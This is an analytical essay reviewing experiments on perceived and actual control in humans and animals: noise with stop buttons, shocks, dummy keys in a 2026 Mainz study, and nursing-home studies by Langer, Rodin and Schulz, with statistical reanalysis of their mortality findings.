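The best-supported harm is slower learning once rewards depend on behaviour again. Experimenters have found this in pigeons, rats and people. The revised theory of helplessness does not explain it, but that doesn't show that the original theory is right, because much of the evidence fits a more specific explanation. A rat can learn to ignore a lever, or a child to ignore an adult's praise, without concluding that effort is useless.

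There is far less evidence of distress from free rewards than from shocks, noise and insoluble problems, which have produced fear in rats and low mood in people. Curtis found no change in mood when the uncontrollable outcome was a reward, and the yoked monkeys were mostly no more fearful than monkeys from a standard cage. None of the experiments with food or praise produced anything like the collapse of the dogs in the shuttle box.

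The yoked monkeys, which received rewards whatever they did, were less bold than the masters, which had earned theirs. The masters approached the robot, explored the playroom and found ways to cope when separated from their companions. Whether the yoked monkeys' timidity counts as a harm depends on what a young monkey should be able to expect. They had lost nothing compared with life in a bare cage, but they were more timid than the masters despite receiving the same food, water and treats.

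## Stop buttons that were never pressed or never worked

A false belief in control did not protect Curtis's students, but experiments with noise and electric shocks have had more encouraging results. In some, people had a way to stop the noise, though hardly anyone used it, and in others, people wrongly believed they were shortening the shocks. Both groups coped better than people who went through the same noise or shocks without believing they had any control.

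### Noise with a button nearby

David Glass and Jerome Singer published the best-known of these experiments between 1969 and 1972. People complain about noise, but it may be hard to find a difference between the work they do in a noisy office and the work they do in a quiet one. Glass and Singer suspected that people adapt to noise, but that adapting has harmful effects that appear only once the noise is over, so they tested people afterwards.

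In *Making Your World More Livable*, Singer and Glass describe exposing two groups to the same loud, unpredictable noise while the participants worked. One group had a button that would stop the noise, but the experimenters said they would rather nobody used it. Most of that group never pressed it, so they heard as much noise as the people without a button.

Afterwards, the people without a button made mistakes in proofreading and arithmetic. They also gave up quickly on frustrating puzzles and were unwilling to do favours. The people with a button showed almost none of these after-effects. Singer and Glass call the difference startling, but they were writing for the general public and give no scores, so their account does not show how large it was.

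These people had learned that they had control from a sentence of instructions, whereas rats learn it by turning a wheel and feeling the shock stop. In Mainz, a few sentences telling people that they were excellent at coping had no effect. But a claim about one's own character is easier to doubt than a claim about a button on the table, and nothing that happened later contradicted the claim about the button.

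The result does not fit easily with the findings of Hiroto and Seligman, whose students did no worse after hearing noise they had never tried to stop. The people without a button had not tried to stop their noise either, yet they did worse. The reason may be that Hiroto and Seligman's students only had to sit through a series of similar tones, while Glass and Singer's participants had to work through noise that came without warning.

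Predictability made a large difference in Glass and Singer's research. Loud noise at regular intervals annoyed people but left no after-effects. Mild noise at irregular intervals did not seem to bother them, but it did leave after-effects. People can therefore be worse off without realising it, so only asking them how they feel would miss the harm.

A button might also help for reasons other than control. Someone who could stop a noise and doesn't has more or less agreed to put up with it, and people may mind a hardship less when they have chosen it. Experimenters who offer a way out may seem more considerate, which could explain why the people with a button were more willing to do favours, though it is less clear why this would improve their arithmetic.

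Singer and Glass also use control to explain a Swedish study of train commuters. Passengers who boarded at the first stop and travelled for 100 minutes felt less stress than those who boarded halfway and travelled for 50, even though everyone got a seat. Those who boarded first could choose where to sit, whom to sit with and where to put their bags. But they used this control, and they probably also started in an emptier carriage, so we can learn little from the comparison about the effect of merely believing one has control.

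*Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans* also concerns actual control. Ten healthy volunteers heard 100-decibel noise on two days and could control it on only one of them. After the uncontrollable noise, they felt more helpless, tense, anxious and depressed, and their blood contained more of the hormone that triggers cortisol release. The sample was small, but each person served as their own comparison.

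### A limit on how bad things can get

*Controllability and human stress* (1979) suggests why a stop button might help people who never press it, even though the noise stays just as loud. According to its minimax hypothesis, named for keeping the maximum danger to a minimum, people who control an unpleasant event think that relief comes from their own response. They can count on that response next time, so they know that things will never get worse than they are prepared to allow. People without control lack this guarantee because they attribute relief to something less dependable.

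This fits the unused button well, because a person can know that the noise has a limit without pressing it. According to the paper, the evidence at the time was largely consistent with the hypothesis, but wholly consistent only if unpleasant events were also assumed to hurt less when a person is relaxed beforehand. That assumption needs separate evidence, because it is used to account for results that the hypothesis alone does not explain.

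The hypothesis also explains some findings better than others. A guarantee should make people less afraid during the noise, but it is not obvious why it should improve their proofreading afterwards, when there is nothing left to fear. Perhaps people who have been less afraid are less tired.

If the hypothesis is correct, control is valuable because it provides a guarantee, and an equally dependable guarantee from another source should work just as well. A patient who trusts her dentist to stop when she raises her hand can expect the pain to be limited, even though the dentist controls the drill.

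### What a working button adds before anyone presses it

Suppose that one person has a working button and another has a dummy with no wires behind it. Both believe that their button would stop the noise at once. The two buttons provide very different amounts of actual control:

$$\Delta P_{\text{working}} = P(\text{noise stops} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{noise stops} \mid \text{no press}) = 1 - 0 = 1$$

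$$\Delta P_{\text{dummy}} = 0 - 0 = 0$$

Someone who never presses a stop button can't learn from experience whether it works. If one person has a working button and another has a broken one, both hear the same noise and have the same reasons for confidence until one of them presses. Any benefit that comes from their experience up to that point must therefore be the same.

It follows that the people in Glass and Singer's experiment who never pressed the button would have benefited just as much from a disconnected one, provided they believed just as firmly that it worked.

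The working button is still better, because only it would have prevented injury if the noise had suddenly become loud enough to damage someone's hearing. The argument also applies only until someone first presses the button.

### Shocks that became shorter for everyone

In 1970, Geer, Davison and Gatchel tested the effects of control that people only believed they had. They gave 40 participants ten six-second electric shocks and asked them to react as each one began. They then told half the participants that reacting faster would make the shocks shorter, and told the rest only that the shocks would be shorter. Every shock after that lasted three seconds, however quickly anyone reacted.

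The participants who believed they were shortening the shocks were less agitated. Geer and his colleagues measured this through skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. The believers' skin conductance rose less when each shock began, and it had fewer spontaneous rises.

This is clearer evidence for an effect of belief than the noise experiments provide. Both groups expected shorter shocks and received them, so the believers were not simply more optimistic about what was coming. If anything, the other group had more reason to expect shorter shocks, since theirs did not depend on their performance. The believers did have a reason to concentrate on their reactions, which might have distracted them from the pain, but trying hard usually makes people sweat more rather than less.

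The belief was false because slow reactions would have worked equally well:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{short shock} \mid \text{fast}) - P(\text{short shock} \mid \text{slow}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

It was also very hard to see through. The participants who tried to be quick got short shocks every time. They could have discovered that speed made no difference only by deliberately reacting slowly, which they had no reason to do if they believed the experimenters.

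But calmer skin responses do not establish greater wellbeing. The experiment also had no group whose reactions actually shortened the shocks, so it cannot show whether false control works as well as real control.

### Pain in the scanner

Later researchers used brain imaging to study the effect of false control. *Perceived control as a resilience factor* (Meier, Kollmann and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Salomons and three colleagues (2004) changed whether people believed they could control a painful stimulus but kept the stimulus the same. When people thought they had control, several regions that usually respond to pain were less active, including the insula (a fold deep in the side of the brain) and the anterior cingulate cortex (near the midline). Other work links perceived control to lower ratings of pain.

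Weaker activity in these regions may mean that people who thought they had control felt less pain, or that the same amount of pain alarmed them less, since the insula also responds to social exclusion. Either would be a benefit. The finding also makes it less likely that people in such experiments report feeling better only to please the experimenter, since hardly anyone could deliberately change the activity of their insula.

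The effect of belief can also outlast the shocks. In an experiment by Wanke and Schwabe (2020), actual control over electric shocks made no difference to how well people later held information in mind, but people who felt they had lacked control did worse. People were not assigned to feel this way, however, so those who were struggling anyway may have been more likely to report it.

### Keys that did nothing

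A false belief in control can help only people who hold it. The experiment in Mainz also shows how many people come to believe they have control when their keys do nothing. Of its 168 participants, 50 had working keys, 80 had keys with no effect, and 38 did the task without shocks or noise.

In each round, the shocks and noise went on for several seconds before a triangle, square or circle appeared on the screen. Each shape matched one of three arrow keys, and participants had to learn the matches by trial and error. For people with working keys, pressing the right key within three quarters of a second ended the round. A wrong or late press led to four more seconds of shocks and noise.

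The people whose keys did nothing received the same instructions. Meier and colleagues set the length of this group's rounds to the average for a set of ten people with working keys, so both groups endured about nine seconds a round. To discourage the group without control from thinking that the keys worked, they also showed it the shapes earlier, so that the shocks usually continued for a while after a press.

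In this task, even people with working keys pressed the right one in time in only 53 per cent of rounds, and they rated their control at 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The people who received no shocks gave the highest rating, 5.8, although they only had to press a key quickly when a shape appeared. Ratings of control therefore seem to depend partly on how unpleasant the situation is.

After every ninth round, participants rated how much control they felt, giving five ratings each. Meier and colleagues used a statistical method that groups people by how their ratings change over time to divide the 130 people who received shocks into three classes. One class felt little control throughout, one felt a moderate amount throughout, and one felt more as the rounds went on.

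| Perceived control | Keys worked | Keys did nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Rising | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Medium | 21 | 31 | 52 |

Of the 80 people without control, 42 were in the class with low perceived control. The other 38 felt at least moderate control, even though the researchers had tried to prevent this illusion. General self-efficacy does not explain the difference, because it was about the same in all three classes.

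### Helplessness, low mood and real control

The low class felt more helpless than the other two, even after Meier and colleagues adjusted for whether the keys worked. Class accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in helplessness and about 9 per cent of the variation in how far mood sank during the task. The low class's mood sank significantly further than the medium class's, but not significantly further than the rising class's. Anxiety did not differ between the classes. Actual control reduced helplessness but made no significant difference to low mood.

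Meier and colleagues also note that the medium class did as well as the rising class on every measure, although most of the medium class had keys that did nothing and most of the rising class had keys that worked. They suggest that a slightly exaggerated sense of control may be good for people. That goes beyond the evidence, because groups of 52 and 28 are too small to show that the two classes did equally well, and 21 of the 52 people in the medium class had real control.

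The adjustment for actual control is also incomplete, because it accounts for whether a person's keys worked but not for how well the person used them. Among people with working keys, those in the low class pressed the right key in only 26 per cent of rounds, compared with 63 per cent in the medium class, so they felt little control because they actually had little. The low class as a whole also received about a quarter of a second more shock and noise per round than the medium class, or roughly 12 seconds over the whole task. Some of the apparent effect of perceived control may therefore be an effect of actual control.

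The helplessness ratings are also hard to interpret because participants rated their control at the same moments and on the same kind of scale. Someone who has just reported having no control will probably also report feeling helpless. The change in mood is a better test because a separate questionnaire measured mood before and after the task. But a worsening mood may also make people feel less in control, so even this link could run in the opposite direction.

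Women felt less control than men and found the shocks and noise more unpleasant. Low perceived control was associated with a larger increase in negative feelings among women but not among men. Actual control also protected only women from this increase, which is almost the reverse of the finding in rats, where control protected only males.

### A second experiment, with men only

The 2026 study avoids some of these problems because nobody in it had control. The 116 participants were all healthy young men. Each went through the same 45 rounds in a random order, and the keys he pressed did not change their lengths. This time, the shape appeared about one to five seconds before the round was due to end, so the shocks sometimes stopped soon after a key press, which could make it seem that the press had worked.

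Most of the men felt they had little control. The same statistical method this time produced two classes instead of three, which suggests that the classes are convenient summaries rather than natural types of people. The 68 men in the low class rated their control at 1.3 out of 7 on average, and their ratings fell as the task went on. The 48 in the high class averaged 3.5, still below the middle of the scale, so even their illusion of control was weak.

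The class with high perceived control felt much less helpless, as in the first experiment. But the two classes did not differ in how much their low mood or anxiety increased during the task. Perceived control was therefore no longer linked to low mood in this experiment, where everyone had the same actual control. The link may have disappeared because it was never very strong or because the sample was different, but the result weakens the case that an illusion of control protects mood.

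Meier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the men who felt more control also handled a different kind of stress better. At an earlier appointment, the men had done timed mental arithmetic and rotated shapes in their heads while in a brain scanner. A panel of supposed experts watched them over a webcam and told them to do better.

Meier and colleagues predicted that men in the high class would release less cortisol under this pressure, but among the men whose cortisol rose, those in the high class released more. They also expected the high class to show more activity in the part of the prefrontal cortex that protects rats that have control, but it was more active in the low class. The rear part of the insula became less active under stress in the high class but not in the low class.

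They interpret these results as signs that the high class responds to stress more flexibly. This interpretation is reasonable, because a burst of cortisol can help a person deal with a challenge and then calm down. But they arrived at it after seeing the results, and less cortisol would also have counted in favour of perceived control.

The men in the high class also reported fewer physical symptoms, such as aches and tiredness, over the previous weeks, but not less depression or anxiety. The study's summary describes them as having a less external locus of control, but that difference was not statistically significant.

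None of these findings shows that an illusion of control improves anyone's health. Meier and colleagues measured the symptoms and ran the scanner test before the men touched the useless keys, so feeling in control of the keys cannot have affected either. They chose this order because they were using the ratings as a sign of a lasting tendency to feel in control. Such a tendency might protect people, but good health might also make people feel more in control. The men in the low class found the shocks more unpleasant, although the current they received was not significantly different. Greater sensitivity to discomfort could explain their low ratings of control, physical symptoms and helplessness.

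### Pressing the button

The experiments differ in how easily people could discover that they had no control. People given Glass and Singer's button rarely pressed it. Geer's participants acted on every trial, but relief always followed. In Mainz, people pressed their keys up to 45 times, and relief often did not follow. In both Mainz experiments, most people without control felt that they had little control.

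A dummy button is hard to make convincing to someone who presses it. If the noise stops whenever the person presses and continues otherwise, the button works. A button that does nothing can pass a test only if the noise was about to stop anyway. Geer and his colleagues managed this by shortening every shock, so the believers got what they wanted on every trial. Someone who wanted to maintain a false belief for longer would have to keep correctly predicting what people were about to ask for.

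People who have agreed to press a stop button only if the noise becomes unbearable are also likely to wait until then to press it. If the minimax hypothesis is right, the button had been valuable because they believed it limited how bad things could get. If it doesn't work, they learn that there is no limit when the noise is already unbearable.

Researchers have not measured how people respond after learning that their stop button never worked. The men in the 2026 study were told only after their last appointment, when the measurements had ended. The closest evidence comes from Langlois and colleagues, who gave students a choice between envelopes that the students knew were identical. Those students felt as helpless as students given no choice, so a button that everyone knows is a dummy would probably do little good.

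Finding out later that a stop button never worked could be worse than knowing all along. Reactance could make people angry about losing control they thought they had. They would also know that somebody had deceived them, and might reasonably wonder what else was untrue. But the deception might have spared them some distress in the meantime, and learning the truth would not undo that. No experiment has compared finding out later with knowing all along.

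The experiments were also too short to show how long such a belief can last. The 45 rounds in Mainz took about ten minutes. Over longer periods, even a small chance of pressing adds up. Suppose that a person has a one per cent chance of trying the button on any given day. The chance that they will have tried it at least once within a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{365} \approx 0.97$$

The one per cent figure is invented, and some people might never press the button. But among people who live together, only one has to press it and tell the others what happened.

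Outside the laboratory, people live with unpleasant noise for years. *Human response to environmental noise* reports a survey of 1,015 people about aircraft noise. Those who felt more control over the noise suffered less from some of its effects but not others, and perceived control predicted these effects better than the actual noise level did. This fits the idea that belief matters over long periods, but people who suffer badly may feel less control because they have tried complaining and closing the windows, and concluded from experience that neither helps.

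## The nursing home residents who were told to decide for themselves

Experiments with noise and shocks last minutes or hours, but people in nursing homes can go for years with hardly anything to decide. Staff choose when residents get up, what they eat and how they spend the evening. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that this was partly why so many residents were in poor condition. They tested whether giving residents decisions to make could reverse some of the decline at a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut.

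### Two speeches and a houseplant

Langer and Rodin picked two floors with similar residents and decided at random which floor would get which treatment. They studied 91 people aged 65 to 90 (47 on the fourth floor and 44 on the second) and left out anyone who was bedridden or could not communicate.

The home's administrator called a meeting in the lounge on each floor. She told the fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could decide where to meet their guests and what activities to take up, according to Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010). They each got a houseplant to look after and could choose which of two evenings to watch a film. She told the second-floor residents that the staff were responsible for them. They also got houseplants, but the nurses watered the plants, and staff told the residents which evening to watch the film.

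The fourth-floor residents gained very little actual control. For the film, ΔP rose from zero to one, because the evening they saw it now depended on their choice. But other people still ran the home and provided the meals, the nursing and the film.

| | Told to decide for themselves | Told that staff would look after them |
|---|---|---|
| Average happiness out of 8, before and after | 6.31, then 6.65 | 5.99, then 5.84 |
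| Said they felt happier | 48% | 25% |
| Rated as improved overall | 93% | 21% |
| Entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar | 10 people | 1 person |

Langer and Rodin measured happiness a week before the speeches and three weeks after them. The gap between the two floors widened by about half a point on an eight-point scale, a statistically significant change. But according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, this comparison covers only 45 of the 91 residents. If those who gave no usable answers were mostly ill or miserable, the averages describe the healthier half of each floor.

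The behavioural results do not depend on questionnaire answers. More fourth-floor residents went to see the film, whereas a similar check a month before the speeches had found no difference in attendance. The jelly-bean contest produced the largest gap, but one enthusiast could have persuaded several neighbours on the corridor to enter, so the ten entries may not reflect ten separate changes of attitude.

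The experiment is famous as evidence about perceived control, but the fourth-floor residents' ratings of their own control did not rise significantly more than those of the second-floor residents. The question about "control" may have been too abstract, or there may have been too few answers to detect a difference. Or something else may have made the residents livelier, such as having a plant to water or hearing the administrator address them as competent adults.

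### Seven deaths and thirteen deaths

Rodin and Langer went back to the home 18 months later and published what they found in 1977. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more favourably, and indicators of their health were better. Fewer of them had died, too. The psychologist Christopher Green set out the numbers for a mailing list of psychology teachers (Green (2014) was answering a colleague who had found no serious errors in the study):

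| | Died | Survived | Total | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to decide for themselves | 7 | 40 | 47 | 15% |
| Told that staff would look after them | 13 | 31 | 44 | 30% |

Of the plant-watering residents, 85 per cent were still alive, compared with 70 per cent of the other group. Their death rate was half as high, which retellings sometimes misreport as twice as many survivors.

Rodin and Langer originally reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference. A z-score measures how large a difference is compared with the differences chance usually produces, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when z is above 1.96. Chance alone would produce a score at least this far from zero only about twice in a thousand tries. But they had miscalculated, and a year later they published a correction that changed the score to 1.73 and called the result "only marginally significant".

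Anyone can check this from the number of deaths. Altogether 20 of the 91 residents died, or 22 per cent. If the speeches made no difference, both floors should have had roughly that death rate, and the gap between them would typically be about

$$\sqrt{0.22 \times 0.78 \times \left(\frac{1}{47} + \frac{1}{44}\right)} \approx 0.087$$

or 8.7 percentage points. The actual gap was 14.7 points, so

$$z = \frac{0.295 - 0.149}{0.087} \approx 1.69$$

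This is slightly below the corrected figure because Rodin and Langer transformed the percentages before comparing them. A z-score of 1.69 corresponds to a probability of about 9 per cent. The formula is only approximate with so few deaths. By an exact calculation, if the 20 deaths were distributed at random among the 91 residents, the split would be at least this uneven about 13 per cent of the time.

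The difference would have been significant (z = 2.19) with one fewer death on the fourth floor and one more on the second, making the counts six and 14. With eight and 12, z would have been 1.18, and people would probably have forgotten the result.

A 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect is wide, running from about two extra deaths per 100 residents among those told to decide for themselves to about 32 fewer. The counts are also only moderate evidence of an effect. They are about four times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis, that the speeches produced the observed death rates of 15 and 30 per cent, as they would be if both floors had the same death rate. Someone who already thought it plausible that small choices prolong life could reasonably become more confident, but someone who thought it a thousand to one against should still think it very unlikely.

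The experiment was too small to show whether there was an effect on mortality, but some critics have claimed more than that. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, concludes that there was no true effect, and the psychologist James Coyne wrote that the effect was probably spurious and disappeared in the correction. The correction did not change the death counts, however, and failing to rule out chance does not show that chance was responsible.

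The correction has had much less attention than the error. McKnight's, a trade publication for care homes, reported Coyne's count of 848 scholarly citations for the plant study and six for the correction. Textbook publishers have helped the original claim persist. Macmillan, for example, printed a caption that linked the residents' new responsibilities to lower death rates without mentioning the correction.

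### One floor against another

Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to keep neighbours from comparing notes, so any other difference between the floors could explain the results. Hall's suggestions include kinder staff, more sunlight, and fitter residents on the upper floors because they could manage the stairs. The residents told to decide for themselves lived on the fourth floor, and they were slightly happier than the others even before the speeches. Because the random choice was between two floors, the experiment compares only two units, however many people lived on each.

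The psychologist Stuart McKelvie (2014) defended the research in the exchange with Green, pointing out that the people who rated the residents did not know which treatment each had received, and that deaths were only a small part of the results. The first point is a good answer to the suspicion that the raters saw what they hoped to see, although nurses working on a floor might have guessed the treatment by noticing who watered the plants.

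Measuring the residents beforehand also helps rule out some other explanations. If people on the fourth floor had always been more cheerful, that would explain why they scored higher, but not why their scores rose while those on the second floor fell. Another explanation would have to involve something that changed on one floor during those few weeks, such as a new nurse or an outbreak of flu.

Deaths, however, can't be compared before and after the speech for the same residents. If the second-floor residents were already frailer, more of them would have died whatever the administrator told them. Langer and Rodin had chosen floors with similar residents, but McKelvie notes that they admitted they did not know everything about the patients. He also notes that the death rates surprised them. That makes it less likely that they went looking for the result, but a surprising result also needs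 stronger evidence.

Coyne told the *New York Times* that the study would not meet today's standards, though he added that this was true of much research from the 1970s, including his own. He also thinks plants and pets could improve residents' health simply by changing what they do. A person who waters a plant has to get up, bend and reach. On this view, responsibility helped the residents by making them more active, and an exercise class might have worked just as well.

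Another problem is that the administrator told the comparison group that the staff were responsible for them. That speech might have discouraged the second floor, whose average happiness fell slightly, and so created part of the gap between the floors. Separating this effect from that of the other floor's speech requires a third group that hears no speech.

### Bird feeders

Banziger and Roush included such a group when they adapted the experiment for a nursing home in Ohio in 1983. In one group, the head administrator encouraged residents to care for themselves and make their own decisions, and each resident had a bird feeder at the window. A second group heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility. A third heard nothing. The study covered only 40 people in all. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* gives their average happiness two weeks before the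 speeches and three weeks after them:

| | Residents' own ratings, out of 7 | Staff ratings, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and a bird feeder | 4.07, then 5.42 | 5.86, then 7.43 |
| Told that staff were responsible | 3.61, then 3.69 | 4.92, then 5.84 |
| No speech | 3.83, then 3.67 | 4.50, then 6.25 |

Only the residents with bird feeders reported becoming happier, and the improvement was large. Residents told that their happiness was the staff's job did not become less happy. This suggests that responsibility helped and that being told this did little harm, at least over three weeks and in a home where residents were presumably used to that attitude.

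The staff ratings, however, give no sign that responsibility made a difference. They rose in all three groups, and most of all in the group that had heard no speech. Perhaps the staff rated more generously the second time, or life in the home was improving for everyone. This is a reason for some caution about the nurses' ratings in Hamden too.

The feeder itself may also have cheered residents up, since birds at the window are pleasant to watch no matter who looks after the feeder. Langer and Rodin had avoided this problem by giving plants to both floors. Residents were also given little responsibility. They were told to let the staff know when the food ran low, so they controlled the supply of seed only by asking for a refill.

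*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence and Self-Esteem* reports a trial that checked whether residents noticed they had been given more control, which was unclear in the Hamden study. Fourteen residents heard a message about personal control and got real opportunities to use it, while another 14 heard how committed the home was to caring for them. The first group did notice that they had more choice and responsibility. They also had higher self-esteem and felt more competent, after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. With so few people, the size of the benefit is uncertain. But because the residents who benefited recognised that they had more control, the trial is better evidence than the Hamden study that perceived control matters.

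### Help with a jigsaw puzzle

In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients*, Jerry Avorn and Langer (1982) tested whether taking over a task harms people, whereas the experiments with speeches and bird feeders tested whether added responsibility helps them. They had 72 residents work on a simple jigsaw puzzle. Some residents then had sessions with a helper who assisted them with the puzzle, some had sessions with only encouragement, and the rest were left alone. When the residents later tried the puzzle by themselves, those who had been helped did worse than they had at first.

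Lack of practice doesn't fully explain why the residents who were helped did worse. A person whose helper places the pieces learns less about the puzzle, but the residents who were left alone had no practice sessions at all and still did better. A resident who sees a helper reach for the next piece may also conclude that she is too slow or too confused to find it, which Abramson and colleagues would call personal helplessness.

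In this trial, the harm came from well-meant help. Nobody failed at the puzzle or heard an unpleasant noise, and the helped residents saw it come together even if they contributed little. In this respect, the trial resembles the experiments with free food and undeserved praise, in which animals and people later learned more slowly. But the residents' outcome was worse, because they got worse at something they could already do.

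The trial suggests that carers should be more reluctant to take over tasks that people can manage, even when taking over is quicker. But the result concerns a jigsaw puzzle, and it does not show that residents who were helped became unhappier or did worse at anything else. Without help, someone who cannot wash or dress safely may fall rather than become more independent.

### Choosing the décor together

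A later British experiment gave residents a say as a group. *Patient Daily Living*, a Parentgiving article for families of older people, describes how Dr Knight studied residents moving from two floors of an old care home to the corresponding floors of a new one on the same site. They were frail but did not need special care for conditions such as dementia. Only the upstairs residents decided together on parts of the new home's décor.

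Afterwards, the residents who had made the decisions reported better wellbeing and used the shared rooms more. Control over wallpaper is unlikely to explain this by itself. One person's vote seldom decides a group's choice, so any one resident's ΔP may be close to zero. The residents may have benefited more from talking to one another, seeing that the managers took them seriously, or feeling that the home belonged to them. The experiment also compared one floor with another, so Hall's objections to the Hamden study apply here.

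Knight described the usual approach as a hotel model of care, in which staff provide everything and residents are guests. Managers have a reason to prefer it, because relatives or courts may accuse them of neglect if they let frail people make decisions and something goes wrong. They are less likely to be sued for giving residents nothing to decide.

### From experiments to reformed homes

Since the late 1980s, reformers in the United States have tried to build choice into the ordinary running of nursing homes through a programme they call culture change. Its supporters want homes to feel less like institutions, residents' preferences to guide nearly everything that happens, and front-line staff to have more say. Most homes have adopted only parts of the programme, and which parts varies from home to home.

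One version, the Eden Alternative, fills the home with plants, animals and children to reduce loneliness, boredom and helplessness. Researchers' observations and interviews with staff suggested that residents functioned better, especially physically and socially. But most of the indicators they took from the standard clinical assessments did not change significantly. The results in Ohio similarly depended on whom the researchers asked, and in both places the people delivering the programme were among those assessing it.

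Reforms like these are also poor tests of the effect of control. A resident who gets a cat, a friendlier nurse and a choice of breakfast times may become happier because of any of them. To isolate the effect of choice, researchers would have to compare homes that made all the other changes and differed only in who made the decisions.

There is even less evidence about survival. The Ohio study had 40 residents and the trial on competence and self-esteem had 28, too few to detect anything but an enormous difference in deaths. Larger studies have followed residents' social lives instead of their control. Kiely, Simon and colleagues (2000), in *The protective effect of social engagement on mortality in long-term care*, looked back at the records of 927 residents and linked more engagement with longer survival. The people in Hamden who were told to decide for themselves also became more active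 and sociable, so choice may improve health by increasing engagement. But people close to death often withdraw from company, so poor health can produce the same link.

If responsibility does prolong life, residents may need to keep it for the benefit to last. In another American home, residents who had controlled a student's visits declined after the visits stopped.

A new trial would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Hamden, where the groups had 47 and 44 people. That assumes the researchers assign people to groups individually. If they assigned whole floors or homes, they would need more people and many more buildings, because residents who live together share nurses, food and winter infections.

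## The retirement home residents whose visitors stopped coming

The residents in Hamden could keep their houseplants and go on making decisions after the researchers left. In another experiment published in 1976, residents of a retirement home gained some control over one pleasant part of their lives and lost it two months later. The psychologist Richard Schulz reported the experiment in *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged*.

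Schulz designed the experiment to separate control from predictability, because a resident who asks a student to come on Thursday at three also knows when to expect the visit.

### Four ways of having a visitor

The 40 participants lived in a private, church-affiliated home, and 90 per cent of them were women. Schulz divided them into four groups of ten, and students visited three of the groups for two months. Dickens, Richards and colleagues (2011), in *Interventions targeting social isolation in older people*, give the details:

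| Group (ten residents each) | Decided how often the student came and for how long | Knew about visits in advance | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the visits | Yes | Yes | 85.0 |
| Told about the visits | No | Yes | 79.8 |
| Surprise visits | No | No | 83.4 |
| No visits | – | – | 77.9 |

After two months, the residents who chose their visits and those who were told about them in advance were more active, happier and more hopeful than the other two groups, and had planned more for the coming week. Their daily medication had also increased less.

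However, the residents who chose the visits did not differ significantly from those who were only told about them, and surprise visits did not produce significantly better results than no visits. The benefits were significant only when Schulz combined the groups and compared the 20 residents who knew when to expect a student with the 20 who did not.

Residents who set the time of the visits and residents who were told the time did about equally well. In a popular but mistaken retelling of the experiment, the first group ended up happier and healthier than the second because they had control.

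Knowing when a visitor will come might be enough, because the resident can look forward to the visit, get dressed and be awake when the student knocks. Predictability also mattered in Glass and Singer's experiments, where loud noise at regular intervals left no after-effects.

The case for predictability also has weaknesses. All 20 residents in the half that did better had visitors, compared with only ten in the other half, so comparing the halves mixes the effect of predictability with that of company. One measure was also biased towards residents who knew about their visits in advance. It was the share of the next seven days that they had set aside for special commitments, which could include an expected visit but not an unannounced one. This bias doesn't apply to the measures of happiness, hope or medication.

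The experiment was also too small to show that control adds nothing to predictability. With ten people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, over four times the effect that Fielder and colleagues found with their wheel game. If choosing the visits had helped by that smaller amount, Schulz would have had about a one in ten chance of finding a significant difference.

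Dickens and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias. They could not tell how Schulz assigned people to groups or whether those measuring the outcomes knew who was in which group, and they judged that he had not reported all his results.

### Two years later and more

Schulz and Barbara Hartman Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment, and published the results in 1978 as *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*. They looked at health and at "zest for life". According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Schulz & Hartman-Hanusa (1978)*, zest for life was a single score, from 1 for someone completely hopeless to 9 for someone extremely enthusiastic about life. (The entry classifies it as a rating by experts but also describes it as self-report, so it is unclear whose judgement the score reflects.)

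The two groups that had gained from the visits had declined sharply, while the other two had stayed fairly stable. The residents who had been happier and more active were now no better off than the rest, and if anything worse.

The popular retelling adds that a disproportionate number of the residents who had controlled their visits died after the visits stopped. This is the most alarming claim about the experiment, and such small groups can hardly support it. Suppose that the visits and their ending had no effect on survival. If three residents died, all three would come from the same half of the sample, either the 20 who had gained or the 20 who had not, about 23 per cent of the time. To reach the conventional standard of significance, at least five residents would have to die, all from the same half:

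$$2 \times \frac{20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 \times 16}{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37 \times 36} \approx 0.047$$

The residents who chose their visits were also the oldest at the start, about seven years older on average than those who had no visits. At the last follow-up, they would have been close to 89 on average. A group of that age will usually have more deaths in three and a half years than a group in their late seventies. But age does not explain the whole pattern, because the residents who were told about their visits declined even though they were younger than those who had surprise visits.

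### Raised expectations

Schulz and Hanusa thought that the experiment had raised the residents' expectations and then violated them. For two months, part of the residents' lives had been orderly, and some of them had controlled that part. They came to expect this to continue, but it ended when the students left, and they found that they could do nothing about it.

Schulz and Hanusa used attribution theory, which holds that an event's effect on people depends on what they think caused it, to explain why the residents in Hamden seemed to do better in the long run. The administrator in Hamden had told residents to rely on themselves, so one who became more active could credit her own abilities, which she still had after the researchers left. The retirement home residents had control because a student agreed to come when asked, so they lost it when the visits ended.

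The explanation is sensible, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. In Hamden, the person who ran the home gave the speech, while the visitors in the other home were outsiders. Langer and Rodin assigned treatments to whole floors, while Schulz assigned them to individual residents. The last follow-up in Hamden was at 18 months, and Schulz and Hanusa's first was at 24. The lasting benefit in Hamden is also uncertain, so there may be less of a contrast to explain. A better test would take residents of one home, tell some of them that they are capable of running their own affairs, give others a temporary privilege, and compare how well the two groups are doing a year after the privilege ends.

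The follow-up also came late. Disappointment should be worst in the first days or weeks after the last visit, but Schulz and Hanusa took their first measurement two years later, so their figures cannot show whether the residents declined sharply when the students left or gradually over the next two years. And if it is implausible that a speech and a houseplant could keep people alive 18 months later, it is equally implausible that the end of two months of visits could damage residents' health for years.

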